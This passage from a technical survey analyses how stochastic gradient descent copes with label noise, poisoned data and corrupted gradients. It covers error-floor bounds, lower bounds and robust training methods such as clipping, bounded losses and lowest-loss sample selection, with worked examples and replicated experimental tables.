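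For regularised logistic loss, an attacker who flips a fraction ε of the labels changes the average gradient by at most εX, so the floor is εX/λ. This equals the earlier bound on the shift of the exact minimiser. The step-by-step bound also applies when the errors don't come from a fixed dataset, but it requires B to limit the error at every point the parameters visit, not only at w*.

With a constant step size, each step of the recursion after an error shrinks the error's effect by the factor 1 − αμ. At αμ = 0.01, half of the effect is gone after 69 steps, so an attacker who can corrupt only a few gradients does the most damage near the end of training. With the common schedule αₜ = 1/(μt), an error at step s enters with weight 1/(μs), and the later steps multiply it by s/T, where T is the total number of steps. Every error therefore ends up with the same weight, 1/(μT), regardless of when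 it occurs. Apart from the first L/μ steps, whose step sizes are too large for the contraction to apply, the final shift is at most the average length of the errors divided by μ.

### Sampling noise shrinks with the step size, bias does not

SGD's random draws add a second kind of error, sampling noise, which averages to zero. If its expected squared length is at most σ², the root-mean-square distance to w* settles at or below

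B/μ + σ√(α/μ).

When the training set contains flipped labels, the gradient from a single draw has either no error or a large one. Only the average error over draws counts towards B, and the variation around that average is part of the sampling noise. In a regularised linear model with logistic loss, σ is at most X, because the regulariser's part of the gradient is the same for every example. With X = 1, λ = 0.1 and 10% flipped labels, the corruption term is 1.0 at every step size, while the noise term is at most 1.0 at α = 0.1 and at most 0.1 at α = 0.001.

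In research on optimisation, an error that does not average to zero is called a bias. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a corresponding result for the objective. In the notation used here, after enough steps its expected excess over the minimum is at most

B²/(2μ) + αLσ²/(2μ).

A smaller α reduces only the second term. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) reaches the same conclusion under more general assumptions and calls the part due to bias "uncontrollable". The first term grows with the square of B, so halving the corruption quarters its effect on the objective but only halves its effect on the parameters.

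Ajalloeian and Stich's result needs less than strong convexity. It assumes only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F*),

where F* is the lowest value of F. Some non-convex functions satisfy this condition, and they can have many minimisers. The result then guarantees a low objective without determining which minimiser SGD ends up near.

A bias in the gradient leaves no error floor if its length is always at most a fixed fraction, below one, of the true gradient's length, because it then shrinks to zero as training approaches the minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of compressed gradients, in which a computer sends only the largest entries to save bandwidth. Wrong labels generally don't meet this condition, because they still bias the gradient at the minimum w*.

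### What remains without strong convexity

If an objective is convex but not strongly convex, corrupted gradients can drive the parameters arbitrarily far from the minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich show this with a function of one variable that is quadratic between −1 and 1 and equals |w| elsewhere. Its slope never exceeds 1, so if every gradient is reported as 2 lower than it is, the reported value is always −1 or less. Each step then moves w to the right by at least α, even after w passes the true minimum at 0. A strongly convex function would stop the drift, because its slope exceeds any fixed error far enough from the minimum.

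*Distributed Learning with Adversarial Gradient Perturbations* (Sangsiri and Tao, 2026) proves that no other algorithm can fully repair this. In its setting, a server trains a model using gradients from clients, who alter each gradient by at most B to protect their privacy. The function to be minimised could be either of two convex functions whose slopes never exceed B in size, one with its nearest minimiser at −R and the other at R. The clients can answer every query with zero in both cases, so the server cannot tell which function it has. Whatever it outputs, the excess is at least BR/2 on one of them.

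Sangsiri and Tao also show that an excess of 5BR is always achievable when the server knows that some minimiser lies within distance R of the origin. Their method runs gradient descent but stops as soon as the reported gradient is shorter than 4B, because below that length too much of the gradient could be error.

In this example, a low excess does not mean that the parameters are close to a minimiser. With B = 0.001 and R = 100, stopping at 0 leaves the parameters 100 units from the nearest minimiser, yet the excess is only about 0.1.

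The same argument shows that SGD's floor of B/μ is the best possible under strong convexity. Consider the functions (μ/2)(w − B/μ)² and (μ/2)(w + B/μ)², whose gradients at w are μw − B and μw + B. A reported gradient of μw is off by exactly B in both cases. The minimisers are 2B/μ apart, so any output is at least B/μ away from one of them. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller error unless it has some other way to tell uncorrupted gradients from corrupted ones.

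### A limit on total corruption

For merely convex objectives, the usual substitute for curvature is a bounded parameter space. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, require every parameter vector to have length at most D, and move the parameters back into that set whenever a step leaves it. Let eₜ be the error at step t, with length at most B, and let G² limit the expected squared length of a clean stochastic gradient. After T steps of size D/(√T(G + B)), the average w̄ of the parameters along the way satisfies

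E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ 5D(G + B)/(2√T) + (2D/T) Σ ‖eₜ‖.

The first term is the usual error from stopping after T noisy steps, with a somewhat larger constant. The second is 2D times the average length of the gradient errors. Wang and colleagues treat label flips and altered inputs as gradient errors, so the theorem covers both, including flips that an attacker has carefully chosen.

If the total length of the errors grows no faster than √T, the second term falls at least as fast as the first, and corruption increases their sum by at most a constant factor. For example, if D, G and B are all 1 and T is 10,000, the first term is 0.05. Errors of length 1 add 0.02 if they occur on 100 steps (√T) and 0.2 if they occur on 1,000 steps (10% of T).

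This tolerance is small, since over a million steps √T is 1,000, or 0.1% of the steps. An attacker who corrupts a fixed share of the data causes total errors that grow in proportion to T, and more training never removes the effect of these errors. In the example, corrupting 10% of the steps still adds 0.2 after a million steps, when the first term has fallen to 0.005.

Wang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For some convex function on the interval from −1 to 1 and some way of corrupting its gradients, every algorithm has an excess of at least a constant times 1/√T + (1/T) Σ ‖eₜ‖. For random label flips, the upper bound is loose because it adds the lengths of the errors even when the errors partly cancel.

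Both results concern excess risk, and neither limits how far the parameters move, beyond the trivial limit of 2D. With strong convexity and the schedule αₜ = 1/(μt), the recursion implies that a total corruption of √T shifts the final parameters by at most about 1/(μ√T), which shrinks as training continues.

To test the convex theory, Wang and colleagues trained linear models on 500 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with several levels of poisoning. Excess loss and excess error were lower with more data or less corruption. The curves seemed to change at a corruption level of about 250, close to the square root of 60,000, but this observation comes from the plots, not a formal test.

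The bounded parameter space matters more than it may appear. Gösgens and Van Parys (2025), in *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors*, drop it and assume only that training starts within distance R of a minimiser. Their attacker has a total budget γ² for the sum of the squared error lengths and decides when to spend it. With the standard constant step size, R/(G√(T + 1)), there are problems on which the excess is at least

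γ²R/(8G√(T + 1)).

With redesigned step sizes, the excess never exceeds (R/√(T + 1))(G + γ), which grows with γ rather than γ².

With G = R = 1 and T = 10,000, a corruption budget of γ = 50 is enough to cancel 2,500 of the gradients completely. The standard method can then have an excess of about 3.1, while never leaving the starting point guarantees at most 1 and the redesigned steps guarantee at most about 0.5. The new schedule takes smaller steps early in training, and larger ones later, than the schedule that is optimal without corruption. Gösgens and Van Parys also prove that hardly any improvement is possible for methods that only move against the gradients they have received. But setting the new schedule requires knowing γ in advance, and a trainer rarely knows an attacker's budget.

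All of these results assume that the errors are bounded. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (Jiang, Bai and Li, 2026) instead lets an attacker replace up to q of the T gradients with any vectors. If SGD clips every gradient, the paper obtains an excess that depends on the fraction q/T.

### The best possible rate when an attacker replaces examples

Plain SGD averages whatever gradients it receives. An algorithm that sees the whole dataset can compare examples and discount suspicious ones, and Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, determine how much this can help. Their attacker inspects n clean examples and replaces up to εn of them with anything. Clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, there are d parameters, and D is now the largest distance between two allowed parameter vectors.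 Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the lowest excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee is

Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)).

The term √(d/n) is the usual error from limited data. Once n exceeds roughly d/ε examples, the corruption term √ε dominates, and collecting more data with the same fraction of poisoned examples no longer helps.

The square root makes small amounts of poison surprisingly harmful, since 1% corruption contributes 0.1 rather than 0.01. This happens because a variance limit allows rare, long gradients. Suppose σ = 1 and 1% of the clean gradients have a component of 10 in some direction, while the rest have a component of zero. The variance is just under 1, so it is within the limit. An attacker who replaces exactly these examples moves the mean gradient by 0.1, and the remaining data look normal. If a Lipschitz loss and bounded inputs keep every gradient short, such examples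 can't exist, and the damage is proportional to ε, as in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

When there are many parameters, the optimal error of order σ√ε can be far smaller than the error of plain averaging, even though it shrinks only as the square root of ε. With d = 10,000 and σ = 1, clean gradients can have a typical length of 100, spread over all directions. If an attacker replaces 1% of them with vectors of length 100 that all point the same way, the average moves by about 1, while σ√ε is 0.1.

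Gao and colleagues achieve the optimal rate with projected gradient descent and a robust estimate of each gradient. The estimator finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, reduces the weight of those furthest from the mean along it, and repeats. An earlier method, SEVER, also filtered outliers, but its guarantee needed more examples and required every individual loss to be smooth, while Gao and colleagues require only the average loss to be smooth. Their algorithm estimates gradients from the full dataset at every step, so it needs much more computation than SGD, and the theory covers only convex problems.

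### Replacing one example

Hardt and colleagues study how SGD responds when a single training example changes. They call an algorithm uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any other example by at most a fixed amount. That amount also limits the expected gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data.

Their proof runs SGD on both datasets with the same random draws. Most of the time, both runs draw an example that the datasets share, and the contraction shrinks the distance between the two parameter vectors by the factor 1 − αμ. With probability 1/n they draw the example that differs. The two gradients then have length at most G each, so the step adds at most 2αG. On average,

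new distance ≤ (1 − αμ) × old distance + 2αG/n.

This is the earlier recursion with B = 2G/n. The expected distance never exceeds 2G/(μn), and the loss on any example changes by at most

2G²/(μn),

however long training lasts. The result assumes that each example's loss is smooth and strongly convex, that α is at most 1/L, and that training stays in a bounded region where G is finite.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, a step on a shared example is guaranteed only not to increase the distance, so differences can accumulate. The expected distance is at most 2G/n times the sum of the step sizes, and the change in loss is at most 2G²/n times that sum.

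With n = 10,000, G = 1 and μ = 0.1, the strongly convex limit is 0.002 for both distance and loss. Under plain convexity with α = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 after one pass through the data and 20 after a hundred passes. A decreasing step size slows this growth. Over a million steps, the step sizes sum to 100,000 if held constant at 0.1, about 200 if they follow 0.1/√t, and about 1.4 if they follow 0.1/t. However, the 0.1/t schedule moves the parameters so little that SGD may stop far from the minimum. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a balance between optimisation error, which falls with further training, and instability, which rises.

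Stability theory normally considers replacing one training example, but the same argument covers poisoning. If an attacker replaces εn examples, SGD runs on the clean and poisoned data draw differing examples with probability ε at each step. Under strong convexity, the expected distance between their parameters is at most 2εG/μ. With convexity alone, the bound is 2εG times the sum of the step sizes. Early stopping therefore limits the influence of poisoned data in convex problems, just as it delays the memorisation of wrong labels in deep networks.

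For non-convex losses, even a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues still obtain an upper bound for step sizes c/t, but it grows as a power of the number of steps. Weight decay counteracts this growth by limiting the factor by which a step can multiply the distance to 1 + α(L − λ). The distance is sure to shrink once λ exceeds L, but typical values of λ are much smaller.

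These are worst-case limits, and SGD is often more stable in practice. In *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) derive limits that depend on the data and the starting point. SGD is more stable if it starts where the expected loss is low and, for non-convex losses, where the curvature is small, and they propose choosing the starting point using these criteria. These limits offer less protection against poisoning, though, because they average over replacement examples drawn at random from the same distribution as the original data, and an attacker would choose a much less typical one.

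### Poisoned workers make honest data matter more

Organisations often spread training over many computers, called workers, each with its own data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study how stable such training is when some workers are corrupt. Of the n workers, f are corrupt, and each honest worker holds m examples. The loss on each example is Lipschitz with constant C and strongly convex with constant μ. A central server combines the workers' gradients by averaging the n − f whose values vary least, to try to exclude the corrupt ones.

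Suppose first that the corrupt workers compute honest gradients on poisoned data. Boudou and colleagues prove that there are losses and datasets for which replacing one honest example changes the loss on some example by at least a constant times

(C²/μ) [f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)].

This holds for full gradient descent if it runs for long enough. The first term in the bracket is the extra effect of the poisoned workers, and the second is the ordinary effect of one example among (n − f)m. With 100 workers, 10 of them poisoned, and 1,000 examples each, the first term is 0.11 and the second is about 0.00001, so the first is 10,000 times larger.

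This number measures how strongly the model depends on one honest example while poisoned workers are present, not how far the poisoned data move the model. An example with three workers shows how a poisoned worker can raise it. Two honest workers send the gradients 0 and −C, and a poisoned worker sends slightly less than C. The server averages the closest pair, 0 and the poisoned gradient. If changing one honest example lowers the first gradient slightly below zero, the closest pair becomes the two negative gradients, and the model moves in the opposite direction. Plain averaging would not make this jump, but it would always give the poisoned gradient its full weight.

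Strong convexity again keeps the effect from growing with training time. Boudou and colleagues prove an upper limit of

(2C²/μ) [f/(n − 2f) + 1/((n − 2f)m)]

for any number of steps, whereas for merely convex losses both the upper and lower limits grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Byzantine workers, which can send arbitrary vectors, are more dangerous than poisoned workers. They can observe the other workers' messages and respond to them, whereas a poisoned worker has to commit to a dataset before training. When the loss is convex and at least a third of the workers are corrupt, the factor f/(n − f) becomes at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)). With 49 corrupt workers out of 100, the two expressions are 0.96 and 4.9. Boudou and colleagues have no comparable lower bound for smaller shares of corrupt workers, but in their simulations with 15 workers, a Byzantine attack caused larger generalisation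 errors than the worst poisoning attack at every number of corrupt workers they tried, from one to seven.

### Very wide networks

Wang and colleagues extend their analysis to networks with one hidden layer, trained by SGD with logistic loss. They assume that the gradients of an infinitely wide network at the start of training, used as features, separate the two classes by a positive margin. Under this assumption, a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like a linear model in those features, which lets them prove that its average test error during training falls towards zero as the dataset grows.

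Theory for clean data usually requires a minimum network width. With poisoned data, the proofs also require a maximum width. In the bound for altered inputs, the possible effect of an alteration on the loss grows with the square root of the width, so the guarantee fails for networks that are too wide.

The experiments are consistent with their theorems. Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy kept rising with width on clean data, but on poisoned data it rose, levelled off, and then fell for the widest networks. They note that they have not proved that great width causes this failure. Their theorems show only where their guarantee stops, and they observed the decline on only two image datasets.

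The paper's "label flip attack" changes each label at random with the same probability, so it is symmetric label noise rather than an attack in the usual sense. The theorem for networks therefore does not cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, although the theorem for convex problems does.

Even for random flips, the network theorem allows only about √n wrong labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 0.4% of the labels for 60,000 examples. The limit comes from the linear-odd property of the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z. Flipping labels with probability η adds ηz to the expected loss of an example with margin z, and the proof treats this whole term as harmful. The limit is probably too low, since Zhang and Sabuncu's networks tolerated far more symmetric noise, even with ordinary cross-entropy, when training stopped at the right time.

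## Limiting each example's pull during training

Reducing B, the error in each gradient, lowers the floor B/μ. The trainer can do this by using a loss that levels off, shortening gradients after computing them, or choosing which examples to update on. These methods all reduce the influence of examples whose labels are far from the model's predictions, but their guarantees rely on strong convexity in different ways.

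### A bounded loss with a strongly convex regulariser

Han and colleagues replaced the hinge loss of a support vector machine with two losses that level off at negative margins, and trained with SGD and the regulariser (λ/2)‖w‖². The smooth ramp loss is

r(z) = (1 − s)/(1 + e^(a(z + b))),

where 1 − s is the height at which it levels off, and a and b make the curve follow the ordinary ramp loss as closely as possible. The reversed Gompertz loss is

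r(z) = exp(−e^(cz)),

with c = 2 in their tests. At a height of 2, the smooth ramp is almost exactly 1 − tanh z. Its pull is 1 at margin 0 and 0.0013 at margin −4. For the reversed Gompertz loss, the pulls are 0.74 and 0.0007.

These losses are not necessarily symmetric. As with the ordinary ramp, only a height of 2 makes the smooth ramp nearly symmetric, but cross-validation also chose heights of 1.7 and 3. For the reversed Gompertz loss, r(z) + r(−z) rises from 0.74 at margin 0 towards 1 at large margins.

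Han and colleagues instead call a loss robust for SGD if it meets three conditions:

- its slope approaches zero as the margin goes to minus infinity;
- it is strongly convex near a local minimum;
- it decreases steadily as the margin grows, and its slope is continuous.

The last two conditions conflict, because a loss that always decreases has no minimum at any finite margin. Only the whole objective, including the regulariser, can be strongly convex. With the loss 1 − tanh z and inputs of length 1, examples with positive margins add curvature, while those with negative margins each subtract up to 0.77. The regulariser alone therefore guarantees strong convexity only if λ exceeds 0.77, and most of the values Han and colleagues tried were far smaller.

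Strong convexity is a milder assumption near a local minimum of the objective. At the minimum, curvature cannot be negative in any direction, and if it is positive in every direction, the objective is strongly convex in some ball around the minimum. However, the ball may be very small, and training may start outside it.

Within such a ball, the convergence theorem gives

F(w_T) − F(w*) ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖² / ((2α − 12α²L)T),

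where F is the regularised objective on the noisy labels, w* a local minimum of it and L the smoothness constant. The excess falls in proportion to 1/T, but μ does not appear in the bound. Gradient descent with full gradients reaches the same rate on smooth convex objectives that are not strongly convex.

The theorem also assumes a step size small enough that F never increases. SGD with a constant step size cannot satisfy this close to w* unless every example's gradient is zero at w*. Otherwise, a step from w* on an example with a nonzero gradient raises F.

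A more serious limitation is that w* is a minimum of the objective on the noisy labels, which may be far from the clean solution. Suppose every example belongs to class +1, but only 70% are labelled correctly, with input x = 1, while the other 30% have x = 5 and the label −1. With the loss 1 − tanh z and λ = 0.01, the objective has a minimum near w = 2.4, which classifies every example correctly, and a higher one near w = −0.19, which misclassifies them all. Han and colleagues start training at w = 0, where the average first step decreases w because the mislabelled inputs are larger. Training with small steps then ends at −0.19. The theorem covers convergence to either minimum.

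When training does reach a good minimum, a bounded loss can reduce the parameter shift considerably. In the earlier one-parameter example, flipping 10% of the labels at λ = 0.1 moved the logistic minimiser from 1.63 to 1.24. With the loss 1 − tanh z, the minimiser moves only from 1.57 to 1.49.

Han and colleagues tested linear models on six public datasets with between 16,100 and 4 million training examples, after randomly flipping 20%, 40% or 60% of the training labels. With more than 40% noise, SGD with either new loss had a lower test error on every dataset than SGD with the logistic, hinge or ordinary ramp loss. With less noise, the advantage was smaller. Smoothing the ramp loss helped even with clean labels, reducing the test error on one dataset from 4.02% to 2.55%.

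The results at 60% are hard to interpret because flipping 60% of two-class labels at random produces the same distribution as swapping the classes and then flipping 40%. A method that treats both classes alike should therefore learn the swapped classes, and a more noise-tolerant method should learn them better. A lower test error at 60% needs some other explanation, such as unequal class sizes.

### Clipping turns the loss into a straight line

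Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ without changing its direction. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) showed that for a linear model trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to changing the loss. The gradient ℓ′(z)yx has length |ℓ′(z)|‖x‖, so clipping it caps the slope of the loss at τ/‖x‖. The capped loss follows the original curve where the slope is below the cap and continues as a straight line where the original would be steeper.

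The Huber loss of robust statistics is built the same way, with a quadratic part for small errors and a linear part for large ones, so Menon and colleagues call the capped loss Huberised. For the logistic loss with inputs of length 1 and τ = 0.27, the capped loss is linear for all margins below 1.

On the linear part of the Huberised logistic loss, an example's pull stays constant however badly the model fits it, so a wrong label never loses its influence. The loss is still a convex potential, so by Long and Servedio's theorem, symmetric label noise can make the linear classifier that minimises it no better than random guessing. This result strictly applies to gradient clipping only when all input vectors have the same length, because otherwise the cap on the loss's slope differs between examples.

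Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, re-implemented the original paper's experiments. In one, they drew 1,000 points from tight clusters around Long and Servedio's four points and their mirror images, and flipped 20% of the labels. Linear classifiers trained with the logistic or the Huberised loss did no better than chance on clean test data. They could not reproduce the original figure at the 45% noise rate given in the paper, but their results at that rate still supported the paper's main claim.

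Another experiment used 10,000 one-dimensional inputs centred on +1 or −1 according to their class, plus 50 outliers near +200 or −200 with the wrong labels. The outliers moved the best parameter under the logistic and Huberised losses from infinity to about zero. At w = 0 the loss has the same slope for every example, and each gradient is that slope times the input, so 50 outliers at distance 200 balance 10,000 points at an average distance of 1. The Huberised loss fails here, but clipping itself would not, because it would limit each outlier's gradient to length τ, and 50 such gradients could not outweigh the rest.

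With clipping, a strongly convex regulariser bounds the parameter shift, but the bound is of little use for judging predictions. If slopes are capped at τ and inputs have norm at most X, flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves the minimiser by at most 2τεX/λ. In the one-parameter example with λ = 0.1, clipping the logistic loss at τ = 0.1 reduces the shift from 0.39 to 0.20. The clean minimiser also shrinks, from 1.63 to 1.00, so the relative shift falls only from 24% to 20%. A low threshold therefore has much the same effect as a large λ.

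### Clipping only part of the cross-entropy

Menon and colleagues repaired the method by clipping at an earlier point in the calculation. In cross-entropy, the conversion of scores to the recorded label's probability p already has a bounded slope, while the slope of the logarithm, 1/p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. Capping only the latter at τ > 1 gives the partially clipped, or partially Huberised, loss

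L = log(1/p) if p > 1/τ, and 1 + log τ − τp otherwise.

Above the threshold, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Below it, the loss is the mean absolute error up to scale and shift, and its pull on the label's score is τp times that of cross-entropy. With τ = 10, a label with p = 0.01 has 10% of the pull it would have under cross-entropy, and one with p = 0.001 has 1%.

The paper's guarantee for symmetric noise is that the best classifier on clean labels has an excess risk of at most some constant C on noisy labels. This guarantee is very weak because C is unspecified. The loss never exceeds 1 + log τ, so every classifier satisfies the bound with C = 1 + log τ.

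The symmetry argument gives a more useful constant. With two classes and τ = 2, the loss summed over both labels varies between 1.39 and 1.69. Under noise at rate η, the best clean classifier's excess risk on noisy labels is therefore at most 0.31η. With τ = 10, the bound rises to 1.92η, and with plain cross-entropy there is no bound. Reducing τ makes the loss closer to symmetric but weakens the gradients at the start of training.

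The table gives test accuracies (%) from the replication by Mizrahi and colleagues, who trained 50-layer networks with symmetric noise and used τ = 0.1 for clipping.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% noise | 60% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.8 | 67.8 | 44.0 | 75.4 | 45.8 | 26.7 |
| Cross-entropy with clipping | 89.3 | 78.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
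| Generalised cross-entropy | 95.3 | 82.4 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 40.3 |
| Partially clipped, τ = 2 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 73.2 | – | – | – |
| Partially clipped, τ = 10 | – | – | – | 60.6 | 43.1 | 24.3 |
| Partially clipped, τ = 50 | – | – | – | 75.4 | 49.1 | 26.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the partially clipped loss was the best of these under noise. On CIFAR-100, no tested threshold helped much. At the initial probability of about 0.01, τ = 10 removes 90% of an example's pull, and the network underfits. Raising τ to 50 keeps half of the pull but also most of the harm from wrong labels.

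Several baselines also performed better than in the original study. On handwritten digits with 60% noise, cross-entropy reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 91.1% there, so the partially clipped loss had no advantage on that dataset.

Ordinary clipping raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 24 points at 60% label noise, though the theory gives no reason to expect this. The experiments clipped the average gradient of a batch of 64 or 128 examples. This can shorten the average but doesn't change its direction, so each wrong label still contributes the same fraction of the step. A low threshold mostly slows training, which can delay memorisation much as early stopping does. With clean labels, clipping lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 23.5%, which is consistent with this explanation.

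Clipping each example's gradient before averaging reduces the share of the update that comes from examples with large gradients. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) prove that this achieves the best possible convergence rate on smooth non-convex objectives when gradients are occasionally so large that their variance is infinite. It also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 better than SGD with momentum, with or without ordinary clipping. But they assume that the unclipped gradients are correct on average. Wrong labels break that assumption, so the theorem does not show that per-example clipping protects against them.

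### Absolute error in regression

In regression, a constant pull can be enough. If SGD minimises the absolute error |y − w·x|, each update is

w ← w + α sign(y − w·x) x,

so a label that is wrong by 1,000 moves the parameters no further than one that is wrong by 1. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, studied this method on a stream of examples with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. With probability η, an adversary also adds an arbitrary amount to the label, but must choose it without seeing the input or the noise.

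The absolute error is not strongly convex. Far from the solution the expected loss grows only linearly, and convex objectives of this kind normally give an error that falls as 1/√n after n examples. Pesme and Flammarion obtain 1/n by averaging the parameters over training. A single example's absolute error has a kink where the prediction equals the label and is flat or linear elsewhere. Averaging over noisy data spreads the kinks out, and the expected loss becomes a smooth bowl near the true parameters. Its curvature there is

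0.80 (1 − η̃)/σ

times the covariance matrix of the inputs. The effective corruption rate η̃ is lower than η because it largely ignores corruptions that are small compared with the noise.

The main term of the squared prediction error is of order σ²d/((1 − η̃)²n) for d parameters. It does not depend on the size of the corruptions or on the smallest curvature μ, and the method works for any η below 1. At η̃ = 0.9, the error is about 100 times as large as without corruption, but it still falls to zero as n grows.

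This is possible only because the corruption is independent of the input. A wrong label is then equally likely to push the parameters in the direction of an input or in the opposite direction, so the pushes cancel on average. If the adversary can inspect the data first, no method can guarantee a parameter error much below ση, however large n is. The theorem also doesn't cover flipped class labels, because flipping y changes it by −2y, and y depends on the input.

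In experiments on synthetic data with more than half of the labels corrupted, the method performed nearly as well as least squares trained only on the uncorrupted examples. The Huber loss did equally well with a carefully tuned threshold, but with a threshold five times larger it converged slowly and reached a worse solution. *A Piecewise Lyapunov Analysis of Sub-quadratic SGD* (2025) analyses SGD under the same kind of corruption for a wider class of losses, including the Huber loss and two smooth variants of it.

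### Updating on the lowest loss of k

Another option is to keep the loss function unchanged and skip examples that the model fits badly. In *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020) proposed drawing k examples at each step and updating only on the one with the lowest loss. With k = 1, this is ordinary SGD. Each step requires k loss evaluations but only one gradient computation.

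If every corrupted example has a higher loss than every clean one, SGD updates on a corrupted example only when all k draws are corrupted, which has probability ε^k. At ε = 0.1 and k = 2, that is 1% of steps. Shah and colleagues show that the distance to the clean solution w* is then at most ε^k G/λ, where G bounds the size of the corrupted gradients and λ measures the curvature of the new procedure. This bound has the same form as the floor B/μ, with B reduced from εG to ε^k G and λ in place of μ.

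Selection also weakens the curvature, because it uses the hardest clean examples less often. The clean example with the highest loss gets about kε^(k−1) times its normal share of updates, or one fifth in this case.

The danger is a start from which the corrupted examples have the lowest losses. Their chance of selection is then

1 − (1 − ε)^k,

which is 19% at ε = 0.1 and k = 2, and here a larger k makes matters worse. The average update no longer follows the gradient of F. It follows the gradient of a different objective, which is generally non-convex and may have minima near the corrupted solution.

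Shah and colleagues derive a condition that rules out these bad minima in a one-dimensional model. Clean example i has the loss lᵢ(w − w*)², and corrupted example i has lᵢ(w − w_B)², where w_B is the solution that all the corrupted examples share. Let κ be the largest lᵢ divided by the smallest, so κ measures how unevenly curved the individual losses are. Wherever training starts, it avoids the bad minima if the highest possible chance of selecting a corrupted example is below

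1/(1 + κ^1.5).

If training starts at w_B, the clean examples must pull w far enough for the lowest clean loss to fall below the highest corrupted loss before the ranking by loss begins to change. A corrupted example can pull up to κ times as hard as a clean one at the same distance from its solution. With uneven curvature, the point where the ranking changes can also be up to √κ times as far from w_B as from w*. Multiplying these two factors gives κ^1.5.

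The table converts the condition into the largest fraction of corrupted examples it allows.

| κ | Limit on the chance of selection | Corruption allowed, k = 2 | Corruption allowed, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 4 | 11% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

For squared loss in one dimension, lᵢ is the squared length of the input. If one input is ten times as long as another, κ reaches 100 and the condition allows almost no corruption. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the condition fails.

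Strong convexity plays a different role here than in the shift bound. Each example's loss need only be convex, but the sum must remain strongly convex after any k examples are removed, so that the examples the procedure doesn't skip still determine every direction of w. The main results also assume that w* minimises every clean example's loss, as in regression without noise. Logistic loss violates this assumption because it has no minimum on a single example.

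Shah and colleagues explicitly exclude a stronger adversary. In higher dimensions, their condition also depends on how far the corrupted solutions lie from w*, and a single very distant solution can violate it. They suggest filtering out examples with such distant solutions before training. Selection by loss also assumes that corrupted examples have high losses, and an attacker who knows the rule can look for corrupted examples with lower losses.

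Neural networks were trained on the 60% of examples in each batch with the lowest losses. All mislabelled examples from a given class were given the same wrong label, which is harder to resist than symmetric noise. The table gives test accuracies (%), including results from training on only the correctly labelled examples for comparison.

| Wrong labels | MNIST: SGD | Lowest losses | Clean examples only | CIFAR-10: SGD | Lowest losses | Clean examples only |
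|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.8 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| 20% | 92.5 | 95.8 | 98.3 | 72.3 | 77.8 | 84.4 |
| 30% | 85.8 | 96.0 | 98.2 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 84.7 |
| 40% | 72.0 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 84.4 |

With 40% wrong labels, selection recovered 22 of the 26 points lost on MNIST, but only 1 of the 32 lost on CIFAR-10. Selection kept 60% of each batch, which was the right proportion at that noise rate, so it probably failed on CIFAR-10 because the losses did not separate wrong labels from right ones.

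### Choosing from a range of low losses

The example with the lowest loss in a sample is often one the model already fits almost perfectly, so its gradient is close to zero and the update changes little. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that training with the lowest-loss rule often stalls for this reason. Their method draws k examples, keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses, and updates on one of these at random. Setting q = 1/k gives the lowest-loss rule, and q = 1 gives ordinary SGD. In their tests on polynomial regression and on regularised logistic and hinge losses, intermediate values of q often did better than either extreme, and the best q was often close to the fraction of clean data.

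Haddock and colleagues prove that the method can converge to the clean solution exactly, with no floor, even though it sometimes updates on corrupted examples. A corrupted example passes the filter only if its loss is below a threshold. If enough clean examples lie above the threshold, their losses limit it, and clean losses shrink with the squared distance to w*. For a smooth, non-negative loss, a low value also means a short gradient:

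‖∇Fᵢ(w)‖² ≤ 2L Fᵢ(w).

The gradient of any corrupted example that passes the filter is therefore at most a constant times the distance to w*. These gradients shrink to zero as the iterates approach w*, so they don't prevent SGD from converging to it, provided that strong convexity makes the average pull of the clean examples toward w* stronger than the pull of the corrupted ones.

The conditions require both qk and (1 − q)k to exceed s, the number of corrupted examples in the whole dataset, so every step must evaluate more than 2s losses. The average loss over any set of clean examples that might pass the filter must also be strongly convex, with a constant μ that is large enough relative to L.

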